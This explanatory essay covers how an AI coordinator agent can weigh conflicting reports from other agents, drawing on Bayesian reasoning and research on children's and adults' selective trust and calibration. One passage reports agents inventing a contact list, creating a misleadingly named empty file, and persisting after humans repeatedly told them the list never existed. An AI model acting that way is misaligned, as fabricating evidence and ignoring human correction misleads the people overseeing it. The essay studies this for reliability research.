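# How AI agents in multi-agent systems should learn which other agents to believe

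## The problem of whom to believe

An AI agent that works with other agents gets much of its information from their reports. It often cannot check these reports and has to decide which to believe. Suppose a company wants to close a warehouse and asks an agent, the coordinator, whether the lease lets the company leave early without penalty. The lease, with its amendments and letters, fills several hundred pages. The coordinator puts the question to four other agents, A, B, C and D, which can open the files. A, B and C answer yes, and C adds that it is 99% sure. D answers no. The company's lawyers have marked the agents' earlier answers to questions of this kind. D got 18 of its last 20 right, while A, B and C got 12 of 20 each. The lawyers cannot look at this lease for another month, but the company wants an answer today.

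### Why agents depend on each other's reports

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent as a large language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) together with software that lets it work in a loop. The agent plans a step, acts through tools such as web search or a code editor, observes the outcome and plans again. A multi-agent system has two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. They may do this by sending messages, or just by editing the same file.

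Real systems already have coordinators. In Anthropic's Claude Research, a lead agent plans a search strategy and launches sub-agents that look for information in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. Coding products split work among agents similarly. Elsewhere the arrangement was still rare when Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, since many firms had several agents but few had connected them on purpose.

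The coordinator could read the whole lease file itself, but as *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) observes, checking everything defeats the point of delegating. Even a single check can cost more than it saves. In one of the paper's test scenarios, an archive team can pay 0.30 to try out a junior source before relying on it, but the trial lowers the expected loss from later decisions by only 0.046. Six of the seven language models tested bought the trial anyway.

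How hard it is to check an answer depends on the subject. In programming it is often easy, because the code runs or it fails. Reid and colleagues contrast this with law, where only a qualified practitioner can verify an answer, and with long-range planning, where there is no correct answer to compare a plan with. The lease question is one of the harder ones to check.

### Judging the source and judging the content

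*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes judging a report by its content (what to believe) from judging it by its source (whom to believe). If C cites clause 41 of a lease that has 30 clauses, the coordinator can reject the citation without knowing anything about C. Some contents, such as a logical proof, are believable whoever asserts them, and some, such as a contradiction, are unbelievable even from a trusted friend. Most fall in between, and the listener has to compare them with what it already believes. The coordinator believes almost nothing about this lease, so "the lease has a break clause" and "a later amendment removed the break clause" both seem plausible.

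Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a closely related philosophical problem, which he calls the novice/2-expert problem. Two experts contradict each other, and a novice has no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to decide between them. The novice can try to settle the issue directly or can assess the reliability of the two experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes trying to settle the issue directly as extremely unpromising, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage.

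The coordinator is not quite a novice, since it may run on the same language model as A, B, C and D, in which case it could read a lease as well as they can. But it lacks access to the evidence, so it is more like the juror in another of Goldman's cases, who did not see the crime and hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is without having any view on who did it. Similarly, the coordinator can find out which files each agent opened.

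Judgements of content and source also affect each other. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, you think Gil looks to be in his early twenties, but Lucy, whom you trust, tells you he must be in his early thirties. You have to give up either your estimate of Gil's age or some of your trust in Lucy. Similarly, citing a clause that does not exist should make C somewhat less credible on everything else it reports.

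Sperber and colleagues call the human capacity to make both kinds of judgement epistemic vigilance, a suite of cognitive mechanisms that guard against misinformation from other people. They stress that vigilance is the opposite of blind trust but compatible with trust. For example, people walk through a crowded street without fear of collision because everyone pays some attention to everyone else. On their account, a reliable informant must be competent enough to have the right information and benevolent enough to intend to share it. They consider dishonesty the larger danger among people. Honest error is probably the more common problem among one company's agents, but dishonesty is again a concern among agents from different companies, because they serve different interests.

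Some psychologists doubt that people are vigilant from the start. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues told participants that they were going to learn Hopi words, showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", and then flashed TRUE or FALSE. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true, which suggests that people believe a sentence first and doubt it afterwards. Sperber and colleagues reply that a falsehood about a Monishna has no consequences for anyone. Other experimenters used sentences whose falsity mattered, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic belief. Sperber and colleagues also argue that a listener that believes everything until circumstances call for doubt needs some way of noticing those circumstances, which already takes vigilance. Likewise, telling the coordinator to believe the other agents unless something looks wrong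 achieves little if the coordinator doesn't check for signs of a problem.

### Two opposite mistakes

The coordinator can make mistakes by believing a bad source. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a summary of the Australian study, describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked a second agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The rest took the file as proof that the list had existed and been corrupted. The whole group then tried to recover the list, although humans repeatedly told them it had never existed.

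The coordinator can also go wrong by dismissing a good source. If D has found the one amendment that matters and the coordinator sides with the other three, the company pays the penalty and D's work is wasted. Automation researchers have long treated the two mistakes as a pair, which they call over-reliance and disuse. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports both among Anthropic's Claude models.

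The obvious remedy for models that believe too much is to tell them to be more critical. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested several such instructions. They gave language models a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated a figure such as customer retention. One source disagreed with the rest and backed its estimate with statistics, which were sometimes valid and sometimes impossible, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. They measured how far the model's estimate moved towards the dissenter's, on a scale from 0 (matching the other sources) to 1 (matching the dissenter).

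With no special instruction, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 when the statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid. A checklist naming the exact statistical tests to run lowered the score by 0.39 for impossible statistics and by 0.18 for valid ones. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores by 0.45 and 0.30. Pradhan and Goley call the result blanket skepticism, which is a little harsh on Opus 4.5, since it did begin to distinguish good statistics from bad. But the honest source still lost influence, and the checklist described the flaw in advance, which nobody could do in real use. A vaguer request to think critically had almost no effect on any model's treatment of the impossible statistics.

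### What one report is worth

Probability theory explains why a general setting of more or less suspicion cannot cure both mistakes. It is easiest to see with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false: a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. Let H be the claim that the lease allows a free exit, and let E be a new piece of evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, is then

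$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}.$$

The odds of a hypothesis H after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if H is true divided by the probability of seeing it if H is false. When somebody reports on H, the evidence is that they made that report.

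An informant is any person or agent whose report someone else may believe or reject. Its reliability on a kind of question is the probability *p* that it answers correctly, assumed here to be the same whether the true answer is yes or no. Asked whether a hypothesis H is true, the informant says yes with probability *p* if H is true and 1 − *p* if H is false. So a yes multiplies the odds of H by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a no divides them by the same number. A yes from an informant with 90% reliability multiplies the odds by 9, a yes from one with 60% reliability multiplies them by 1.5, and a yes from one with 50% reliability leaves them unchanged. An informant that is right only 10% of the time is as useful as one that is right 90% of the time, provided the listener knows this and believes the opposite of what it says.

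The condition "whichever way the truth lies" is easy to overlook. If four leases in five allow a free exit, an agent that says yes for every lease will be right 80% of the time. But its yes tells us nothing about a particular lease, because it would have said yes even if that lease didn't allow a free exit.

In this rule, the coordinator's estimate of how likely the claim is before anyone reports sets the starting odds, and its estimate of the informant's reliability sets the multiplier. If only one lease in four of this type allows a free exit, the odds start at 1 to 3, and a yes from an informant it considers 90% reliable raises them to 3 to 1, or 75%. If the coordinator starts from even odds, the same yes raises the probability to 90%.

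Now give the coordinator a single setting of trust, so that it treats all four agents as right with the same probability *q*. Assume also that the agents err independently of one another. Starting from even odds, three yeses and one no leave

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{2}$$

as the odds in favour of yes. That is 81 to 1 when *q* is 90% and 2.25 to 1 when *q* is 60%. More suspicion makes the coordinator less sure of its answer, but as long as *q* stays above 50% the answer remains yes. No amount of general caution will bring it round to D.

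Separate settings can weight each agent by its own accuracy. By the lawyers' marks, taken at face value, A, B and C are each right 60% of the time and D is right 90% of the time. A, B and C each multiply the odds of "yes" by 1.5, or by 3.375 together, and D divides them by 9. The odds are then about 2.7 to 1 in favor of "no", a probability of roughly 73%. If B and C merely copied A, their agreement adds no evidence, and the odds in favor of "no" rise to 6 to 1.

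### The cues and their use

In practice the coordinator doesn't know the true value of *p*, so it has to rely on cues, which are observable signs of how far a report deserves belief. The lease case has three. Past accuracy, or how often an informant has been right before, favours D. Confidence, or how sure an informant says it is, favours C. Agreement, or how many informants give the same answer, favours A, B and C together. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use, including agreement from other experts and past track records, and thinks that the track record may be the best. Confidence is not on his list. The nearest thing he discusses is a quick and smooth performance in debate, which he distrusts because a well-coached witness can produce it.

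For each cue, we need to know how informative it is and whether the listener uses it well. How informative it is depends on the informants. Of all the answers that agents give with 99% confidence, for example, 99% may be correct, or only 60%. A coordinator is right to ignore a cue that carries no information, but makes a mistake if it ignores an informative one. Uninformative cues and poor use of cues also need different fixes, because improving the listener doesn't make a worthless cue informative.

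A listener can succeed by following a cue without understanding why it works. In *Children transition from simple associations to explicitly reasoned social learning strategies*, Blakey, Renner and colleagues (2022) had 109 children aged four to eight choose which of two informants should tell them where a reward was hidden. One informant sat behind a see-through screen and the other behind an opaque one, but from a distance the screens differed only in superficial features such as colour. At first, a child could succeed by learning a rule about those features. The experimenters then changed the scene so that such a rule conflicted with the right choice, and only a child who understood which informant had been able to see would keep choosing well. Three of the seven four-year-olds who had mastered the first stage did so, compared with 23 of the 24 seven- and eight-year-olds who had mastered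 it. The groups are small, but the first stage alone could not distinguish children who understood what the informants could see from those who had only learned a rule.

Language models can also fail to act on a warning sign that they are able to recognize. When Pradhan and Goley showed Opus 4.5 the impossible confidence interval on its own and asked for a statistical review, it identified the flaw every time. In the four-source thread, it questioned the interval in its written reasoning in about 15% of cases, and in 65% of those it still endorsed the source. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that received advice while carrying out tasks. They could evaluate the advisor's plans well enough but trusted the advisor naively.

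Even a listener that responds to a cue can respond badly. In one scenario from Chu and Huang, the best choice is to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeds and to move to one that pays for performance after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and a still more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to choose more protection after a failure than after a success, but they bought too much both times. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better across the benchmark, making the best choice at all three stages in 314 of 324 scenarios. But those scenarios gave the rules governing each partner's performance and the cost of every action. The coordinator doesn't have this information for A, B, C and D, and must estimate their reliability from what it has seen of them.

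## Past accuracy

Past accuracy favours D, but twenty answers give only a rough estimate of reliability. An agent that is right 75% of the time would get 18 or more of them right about one time in eleven. But an agent that is right 60% of the time would do so only about one time in 280, so D's lead is probably not luck.

Much of the research on how people use records of past accuracy is about young children, who depend on other people for most of what they learn and can rarely check it.

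### The two-informant experiment

In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) introduced three- and four-year-olds to two informants, one who named objects correctly and one who named them incorrectly. Both informants then offered names for new objects. Children who could say which informant had been reliable preferred that informant's names. Psychologists call this preference selective trust.

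Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues used a version that has since become typical in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (2007). The child watches a film in which a man puts a brush on the table and asks each of two women in different-coloured shirts what it is. One says it's a brush and the other says it's a plate. The experimenter repeats both answers and asks the child which is right, which confirms that the child can tell who was wrong. This happens with four familiar objects.

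Then the man brings out something the child can't name, such as a part from a toilet or a garden sprinkler. Before either woman speaks, the experimenter asks the child which of them to ask (the "ask" question). One woman then calls the object a toma, the other calls it a danu, and the child has to say which it is (the "endorse" question). Both names are invented, so the child can judge only by how accurate each woman was before. A child who ignores their past accuracy will choose the more accurate woman half the time.

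Pasquini and colleagues varied how often each woman was right. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the more accurate woman. An asterisk marks results they could not distinguish from chance.

| Accuracy of the two women | Age 3: ask | Age 3: endorse | Age 4: ask | Age 4: endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 70 | 67 | 84 | 88 |
| 100% and 25% | 65 | 68 | 79 | 80 |
| 75% and 0% (first experiment) | 61* | 50* | 85 | 80 |
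| 75% and 0% (second experiment) | 58* | 55* | 72 | 69 |
| 75% and 25% | 49* | 51* | 53* | 62 |

Three-year-olds preferred the more accurate woman only when she had made no mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that at this age a single error disqualifies an informant. When one woman had been right three times and the other never, some children objected that neither was any good. But when the women had been right 75% and 25% of the time, three-year-olds could judge above chance which was better at answering, though they didn't ask her or believe her more often than the other. Pasquini and colleagues say they can't explain this result, which doesn't fit their conclusion.

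Four-year-olds behaved as if they were counting errors. Their preference was weakest when the two women differed by only two errors. They may instead have been tracking the proportion of errors. Both women always answered four questions, so the results fit either explanation.

The three-year-olds' rule makes sense for naming shovels. Any adult who speaks the language gets that right, so a woman who calls a shovel a penny is either badly confused or playing a game. But even good agents get some lease questions wrong, so a coordinator that followed the rule would distrust D, which made two errors, as well as A, which made eight.

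The basic finding has held up across many laboratories. Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020), in *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children’s selective trust*, combined 51 studies of three- to six-year-olds and found a medium-to-large preference for the more knowledgeable informant. Four-year-olds endorsed that informant more than three-year-olds did. An earlier review, *Children's Selective Trust* (Tong, Wang and Li, 2019), reports the median preference based on past accuracy. At age three, it was 0.60 standard deviations for ask questions and 0.61 for endorse questions. At age four, it was 0.80 and 0.96. Sobel and Finiasz (2020), in *How Children Learn from Others*, reviewed 63 papers on word learning, with 6,525 participants, and found selectivity even in the youngest samples.

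### Recognising the better informant and believing it

A learner that knows who is more reliable may not act on it. In *Are children’s judgments of another’s accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* (2021), Baer, Malik and Odic gave 374 children aged four to seven a harder task, in which both informants were wrong but one was less wrong. The informants were two contestants who each copied three shapes. One's copies were too large or too small by a factor of 1.2, and the other's by a factor of two or three. The children said who had won and whom they would ask for help in a drawing contest of their own. Then a staged computer failure kept the next target shape from appearing, and the children had to guess whose copy was closer to it.

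Across the four experiments, seven-year-olds named the more accurate contestant as the winner 88% of the time and asked for that contestant's help 80% of the time, but endorsed that contestant's copy only 59% of the time. Six-year-olds scored 77%, 68% and 58%, and four-year-olds were at chance on all three measures.

Some of this gap comes from the last question. In three of the four experiments, the two copies were the same size and so equally close to the missing target, which gave a child who noticed this no reason to prefer either. In the other experiment, the copies differed in size, but seven-year-olds still endorsed the better contestant only 49% of the time, though they may just have been picking the larger shape. In the last experiment, Baer and colleagues reworded the question to make clear they wanted a guess, and the seven-year-olds' figure rose to 67%, still well short of the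 94% who named the right winner.

Four-year-olds in the first naming experiment didn't show this gap, since they endorsed the accurate woman about as often as they asked her. But the gap resembles the one in Claude Opus 4.5, which could spot an impossible statistic and still endorse its source. So asking the coordinator which agent is most reliable is a poor test of whether it will side with D.

### When a good reputation gets in the way

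A listener usually knows more about its informants than their record. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, tested 61 children aged three to five with two teachers, one from the child's own preschool or class and one from elsewhere. All three age groups at first preferred their own teacher. Half of the children then watched their own teacher misname four familiar objects while the other teacher named them correctly, and the other half saw the reverse.

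Three-year-olds endorsed their own teacher's names for new objects almost as often after she had been wrong (57% of the time) as after she had been right (61%). Four-year-olds endorsed her names 52% of the time after she had been wrong and 93% after she had been right. For five-year-olds, the figures were 15% and 88%.

The younger children also misremembered the errors. Just after their own teacher had got everything wrong, 67% of three-year-olds' answers about who had been accurate were correct. After four more questions about new objects, only 27% were, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Four-year-olds fell from 75% to 54%, while five-year-olds stayed at about 90%. Corriveau and Harris suggest that the children misremembered what did not fit their existing picture of the teacher. Each group had only ten or eleven children, so the exact figures are rough, but any listener that relies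 on its general impression of an informant risks the same mistake. The lawyers avoid it because their written marks stay the same whatever D's reputation.

Other social qualities can also weaken children's preference for accurate informants. Tong and colleagues found that when one informant was more knowledgeable and the other had more attractive social characteristics, four- to six-year-olds preferred the knowledgeable one but three-year-olds did not. In the 2019 review, however, the median preference for the accurate informant was about zero (−0.03 for asking and −0.17 for endorsing) in studies where social factors favored the other informant. A confident manner interferes less with the preference for accuracy. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* found that preschoolers tended to reject a confident speaker who had been wrong earlier.

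### Are the children really judging reliability?

As with the two screens, a child may choose the right informant without thinking about reliability. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggests that children may pay more attention to a speaker whose words match what they see, and so learn her new words better. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues point out in *Development of strategic social information seeking* (2021) that the experiment itself first teaches the child to associate one informant with success. A child may instead think that a woman who calls a brush a plate isn't taking the game seriously.

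Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, tested the attention account by reversing the order. Forty-two five-year-olds first heard two speakers apply the same new word to different objects. They then saw one speaker name familiar things correctly and the other incorrectly. Greater attention to the reliable speaker could not have helped the children learn her word, since they heard it before they knew she was reliable. Even so, 69% chose the object she had named, and more than half of these explained their choice by citing her reliability. This is good evidence that five-year-olds can reason about a speaker's reliability, though it doesn't show that three-year-olds do.

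Revising a belief in this way is also useful. If the lawyers mark another batch of D's work next week, the coordinator can reconsider what D has already told it about the lease.

A second criticism is that individual children's choices are unstable. *Savvy or haphazard* (2018) reports experiments in which 176 children aged three to six chose between informants who differed in past accuracy, confidence, or whether they had looked inside a box. A child who did well with one cue was mostly no more likely to do well with another. In the first experiment, the 39 children as a group did not reliably prefer the better informant on any of the three tasks. When children repeat the same task, their first and second scores correlate only weakly, and changing the order in which the informants speak can disrupt performance.

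A score out of four is very noisy. Suppose children choose the accurate informant 80% of the time on average, and their true rates vary between children with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Chance alone then adds a standard deviation of about 20 points to each score, so two scores from the same child will correlate at only about 0.2, even if no child changes.

Children's preference for the accurate informant also lasts. In a separate paper on memory, Corriveau and Harris (2009) raised the worry that children might just be holding the last few answers in mind. But Pasquini and colleagues report that when Corriveau and Harris tested three- and four-year-olds immediately, a day later and a week later, both ages favoured the accurate informant every time, with only a slight decline.

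These replies support the average result, but the task is still a poor measure of any one child. A handful of choices would be an equally poor test of whether a particular AI agent uses track records well.

### How adults take advice

Adults often have an opinion of their own before they hear anyone else's. Researchers measure how far they move with the weight of advice:

$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}.$$

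If you guess that the Suez Canal opened in 1850, an adviser says 1870 and you settle on 1856, your *w* is 0.3. It would be 0 if you ignored the adviser and 1 if you switched to 1870.

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked participants to estimate the dates of historical events and showed them an adviser's estimates. Participants gave more weight to their own estimates than to the adviser's, a tendency known as egocentric discounting. Yaniv and Kleinberger attribute this to people knowing the reasons behind their own opinion but not the adviser's. Participants discounted poor advisers more heavily than good ones. They formed a view of an adviser quickly, and advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

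Discounting advice does the most harm when the adviser knows much more than you do. Suppose that your errors and the adviser's are independent. If you are equally accurate, averaging your estimates cuts your average squared error by 50%, and giving the adviser's estimate a weight of only 0.3 still cuts it by 42%. But if the adviser's average squared error is a quarter of yours, the best weight is 0.8, which cuts your error by 80%, and a weight of 0.3 cuts it by only 49%.

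Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants in *A meta‑analysis of the weight of advice in decision‑making*. Of the features they examined, only information suggesting how good the advice was uniquely predicted how much weight people gave it.

Behrens and colleagues (2008), in *Associative learning of social value*, studied how an opinion of an adviser changes from one piece of advice to the next. Participants chose repeatedly between two options, with a suggestion from another person before each choice, and the trustworthiness of the suggestions changed over the session. The participants' choices fitted a model in which they learned about the adviser much as they learned which option was paying off, by comparing each outcome with what they had expected. In its simplest form this kind of learning follows the rule

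$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(o - r_{\text{old}}),$$

where *r* is the estimate of the adviser's reliability, *o* is 1 if the latest advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets how fast the learner changes its mind. Behrens and colleagues used a more elaborate model that learns faster when the adviser's behaviour has been changing.

This rule explains some of the asymmetry in reputations. If the estimate is 0.8 and α is 0.2, one more correct answer raises the estimate to 0.84, but one error lowers it to 0.64, and it then takes three correct answers in a row to get back to 0.8. An error by a good adviser is more surprising than a success, so it should change the estimate more. By the same reasoning, a success by a bad adviser should change the estimate more than another failure. If people are also slow to forgive advisers with bad reputations, the rule doesn't explain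 why.

### Hard cases

Judging an agent by its past accuracy assumes that the next question resembles earlier ones and that the agent will answer it in the same way. These assumptions are less reliable in several cases.

An early error can make an agent's record misleading. An agent that is right 90% of the time has a one in ten chance of getting its first question wrong, which would leave it with a record of 0%. If the coordinator then stops consulting it, the coordinator never sees the later answers that would have corrected the impression. An unfairly good first impression is easier to correct, because the coordinator keeps consulting the agent and soon sees its mistakes.

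The same error is much weaker evidence against a source with a long history. In *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy*, Guerrero, Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues (2020) gave 114 schoolchildren and 57 university students a booklet in which their own science teacher and the Internet disagreed. One source then made an absurd error, such as claiming that the sound dogs make is called "cratting". Seven-year-olds and adults trusted that source no less afterwards, and ten-year-olds were more likely to side with whichever source had just been wrong. Guerrero and colleagues suggest that people may excuse such a mistake or take it as a joke. The ten-year-olds' behaviour is hard to defend, but the others had some reason not to change their minds, since one odd answer is little evidence compared with years of lessons.

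An agent that has been accurate in one domain may not be accurate in another. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe experiments in which children met one person who was good at naming toys and another who was good at fixing them. From the age of three, children went to the first to learn a toy's name and to the second to have a toy repaired. But young children also expect nice people to be knowledgeable and knowledgeable people to be nice. D's 18 correct answers were about leases, so they are weak evidence of how well D can estimate the cost of moving the stock, and perhaps also of how well it understands leases written under another country's law.

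It is not obvious how finely to divide the questions. If the lawyers sort D's twenty answers into five types of clause, each type has only four answers on average, as few as the children saw. If they group all twenty together, D's skill with simple clauses may hide a weakness with amendments.

The reason for an error also matters. Suppose D made both of its mistakes in a week when the amendments were missing from the shared folder. If the folder is now complete, those mistakes are almost no evidence about whether today's answer is right. *Evaluating and Approaching a Strange Animal*, citing work by Nurmsoo and Robinson, notes that children get better with age at telling valid reasons for an error from unacceptable ones. But they may excuse familiar people more readily than strangers. When Corriveau and Harris asked why a teacher had misnamed things, 40% of three-year-olds said their own teacher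 was "just pretending", against 20% for a stranger. Across all ages, the difference was only marginally significant.

Successes need the same scrutiny. In *When Being Right Is Not Enough*, children chose between two informants who had both been accurate, one unaided and the other always with help from a third person. Four- and five-year-olds preferred to ask the unaided one, while three-year-olds had no such preference. The older children were right if the helper might be absent next time. Similarly, if an agent answers well only because it has a good search tool, its record is a fair guide only while it keeps the tool. If D answered correctly by consulting a lease database that it can no longer reach, the coordinator should expect it to score below 90%.

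## Confidence and calibration

C's claim to be 99% sure could decide the lease question on its own. If the coordinator takes the figure at face value, C's yes multiplies the odds of a free exit by 99. A and B multiply them by 1.5 each and D divides them by 9, which leaves odds of about 25 to 1 in favour of yes. But C got only 12 of its last 20 answers right. If it was 99% sure of all of those too, its yes should count no more than A's plain yes, and the odds are again 2.7 to 1 in favour of no.

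### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Calibration is the match between an informant's confidence and its accuracy. An informant is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence *c* that it states,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = c) = c.$$

Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, for example, 80% are right. Suppose four people each answer 20 yes-or-no questions.

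| Informant | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 99% every time | 12 of 20 | Overconfident |
| Ben | 60% every time | 12 of 20 | Well calibrated |
| Cleo | 100% on four answers, 50% on sixteen | 4 of 4 and 8 of 16 | Well calibrated |
| Dev | 60% every time | 18 of 20 | Underconfident |

Ana, Ben and Cleo are equally accurate, but their confidence is not equally useful. A listener should treat Ana's 99% as 60%. Ben's figure is correct, but it never changes, so a listener can't use it to tell which 12 answers are right. Cleo's confidence does help identify right answers, so a listener can rely on four of her answers and ignore the other sixteen. If the listener can ask only one of them, Dev is the best choice, although Ana sounds much more confident.

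Psychologists often reserve "well calibrated" for people like Cleo. Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020), in *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, define calibration as how well someone's confidence predicts whether they are correct, so Ben would not count as well calibrated. The experiments below mostly use this second sense, and in some of them the ability to tell what you know from what you don't is called self-knowledge.

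### Why people follow confident speakers

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had each judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in two of them the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the advisers were. The rule of thumb that a more confident source knows more is called the confidence heuristic.

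The rule makes sense for a listener who knows nothing else about the speakers, as long as people tend to be surer of things they know. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argued in 2008 that listeners assume this until they learn otherwise. The assumption is often correct. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that advisers' confidence correlated with their accuracy in many studies of advice, though the relationship can be weak and sometimes disappears.

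If confidence only weakly predicts accuracy, an agent should only slightly prefer the more confident speaker. Suppose confident speakers are right 70% of the time and hesitant ones 60%. If a confident speaker and a hesitant one disagree on a yes-or-no question, the odds favour the confident speaker by (0.7/0.3) ÷ (0.6/0.4), or about 1.6 to 1. That gives the confident speaker a 61% chance of being right, which is too low for the agent to stop looking for other evidence.

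One reason for the weakness is that some people express confidence readily whatever they know. Comparing two speakers' confidence therefore mixes differences in knowledge with differences in style. Tracking how one speaker's confidence changes between answers mostly avoids this problem. Some listeners seem to allow for differences in style. In the experiments in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers who made several predictions could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more.

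Young children follow confident speakers too, but only slightly more often than chance. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch showed 96 four- and five-year-olds films of two women who made conflicting claims about unfamiliar animals. One spoke confidently, and the other shrugged and said "I guess". When confidence was the only cue, children sided with the confident woman on 58.8% of trials.

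The other half of the children had first heard the confident woman make mistakes about familiar animals, such as saying confidently that whales live in the ground, while the hesitant woman got the same facts right. They sided with the confident woman on an average of 1.62 of 4 trials, or 40.5%. The younger half, up to about five years and one month, sided with her 49% of the time, and the older half 32%. Sixteen of the 24 younger children could still say which woman had been right, so most had noticed her mistakes but failed to act on them.

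Fobert (2024), in *An Investigation of the Epistemic and Social Credibility Cues Guiding Children's Selective Social Learning*, asked children which speakers they considered knowledgeable. When confidence and accuracy conflicted, three- to eight-year-olds relied on accuracy. When confidence was the only cue, school-aged children expected the confident speaker to be knowledgeable, but preschoolers did not. Preschoolers who follow a confident speaker may therefore be responding only to her manner, without concluding anything about what she knows.

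### When a confident speaker is wrong

In the animal films, the confident woman was always wrong and the hesitant woman was always right, so a child could pick the more accurate woman by counting errors. Experimenters who want to test whether listeners track calibration need informants who have made the same number of errors with different degrees of confidence.

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, used invented court testimony to study how confidence and errors affect credibility. In one experiment, described in The Psychologist, participants read two witnesses' accounts of a car accident and at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

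A confident witness can also have good evidence and still be wrong. *Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023) describes a witness who identifies the wrong passenger because the passenger has an identical twin. Another witness identifies the right passenger, but security footage shows that the passenger's back was turned the whole time, so the witness was guessing. In the experiments, strong evidence restored trust in a confident speaker who turned out to be wrong, and weak evidence damaged trust in one who turned out to be right. This is sensible because a lucky guess is weak evidence that the next answer will be right. The coordinator could apply the same test to C without waiting a month for the lawyers, by checking whether C had opened the amendments before it said 99%.

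Tracking calibration takes some effort. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (2011), Tenney and colleagues presented adults and five- and six-year-olds with two witnesses who had each been right once and wrong once. The first was confident both times, and the second was confident only when she was right. Both then made further claims with confidence. Adults believed the second witness, whose earlier confidence had matched her accuracy. The children believed the first, and so did adults who had to do another task at the same time.

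### The blocks and the machine

The most detailed study of how people use calibration is a 2026 preprint by Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues, *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*. In the first of its five experiments, 296 American adults saw an online cartoon of a machine that plays music when certain blocks are placed on it. An informant brought out two blocks and said that one almost always worked and the other almost never did. She told some participants that she knew this and others that she was just guessing. Then she left, and the participants chose the block they thought more likely to work.

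Next, an assistant tried both blocks. For some participants, the block the informant had recommended failed all six times and the other worked all six times. For the rest, the evidence was weaker, with the recommended block working on two of six tries and the other on two of three. Participants then chose again. Finally, the informant came back with two new blocks and told everyone that this time she knew which one worked.

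At the start, 97.3% of participants followed the informant who said she knew, and 78.6% followed the one who said she was guessing. After the demonstration, 20.3% still chose the confident informant's block and 1.4% still chose the guesser's. Most of these participants had seen the weaker evidence. The last choice tested calibration, because both informants had by then recommended the wrong block and both now claimed to know. Among participants who had seen the clear demonstration, the odds of following the informant who had been confidently wrong were about a third of the odds of following the one who had admitted guessing. Among those who had seen the weaker evidence, the odds did not clearly differ. That is reasonable, because two successes in six tries could be bad luck, and the confident informant may have had good reason to be sure.

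A second experiment with 277 adults added informants who turned out to be right. When informants had been right, participants trusted the confident ones and the guessers equally on the new blocks. Participants trusted confident informants who had been wrong much less than those who had been right, but for guessers the difference was small and not statistically significant.

### Working through the model

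Gelpí and colleagues explain these choices with a Bayesian model in which the listener estimates whether the informant is generally knowledgeable and whether she has self-knowledge. An informant with self-knowledge says "I know" when she knows and "I'm guessing" when she doesn't. An informant without it says one or the other at random.

The model has several settings, and Gelpí and colleagues chose most of them to fit the adults' choices in the first experiment:

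- κ = 0.98 is the share of people who are generally knowledgeable.
- τ = 0.96 is the chance that a knowledgeable person knows about a particular block. For an unknowledgeable person, the chance is 0.04.
- η = 0.80 is the share of people who have self-knowledge.
- δ = 0.01 is the chance that someone with self-knowledge misstates her confidence.
- ε = 0.01 is the chance that someone who knows about a block misreports it. Gelpí and colleagues fixed this value in advance.

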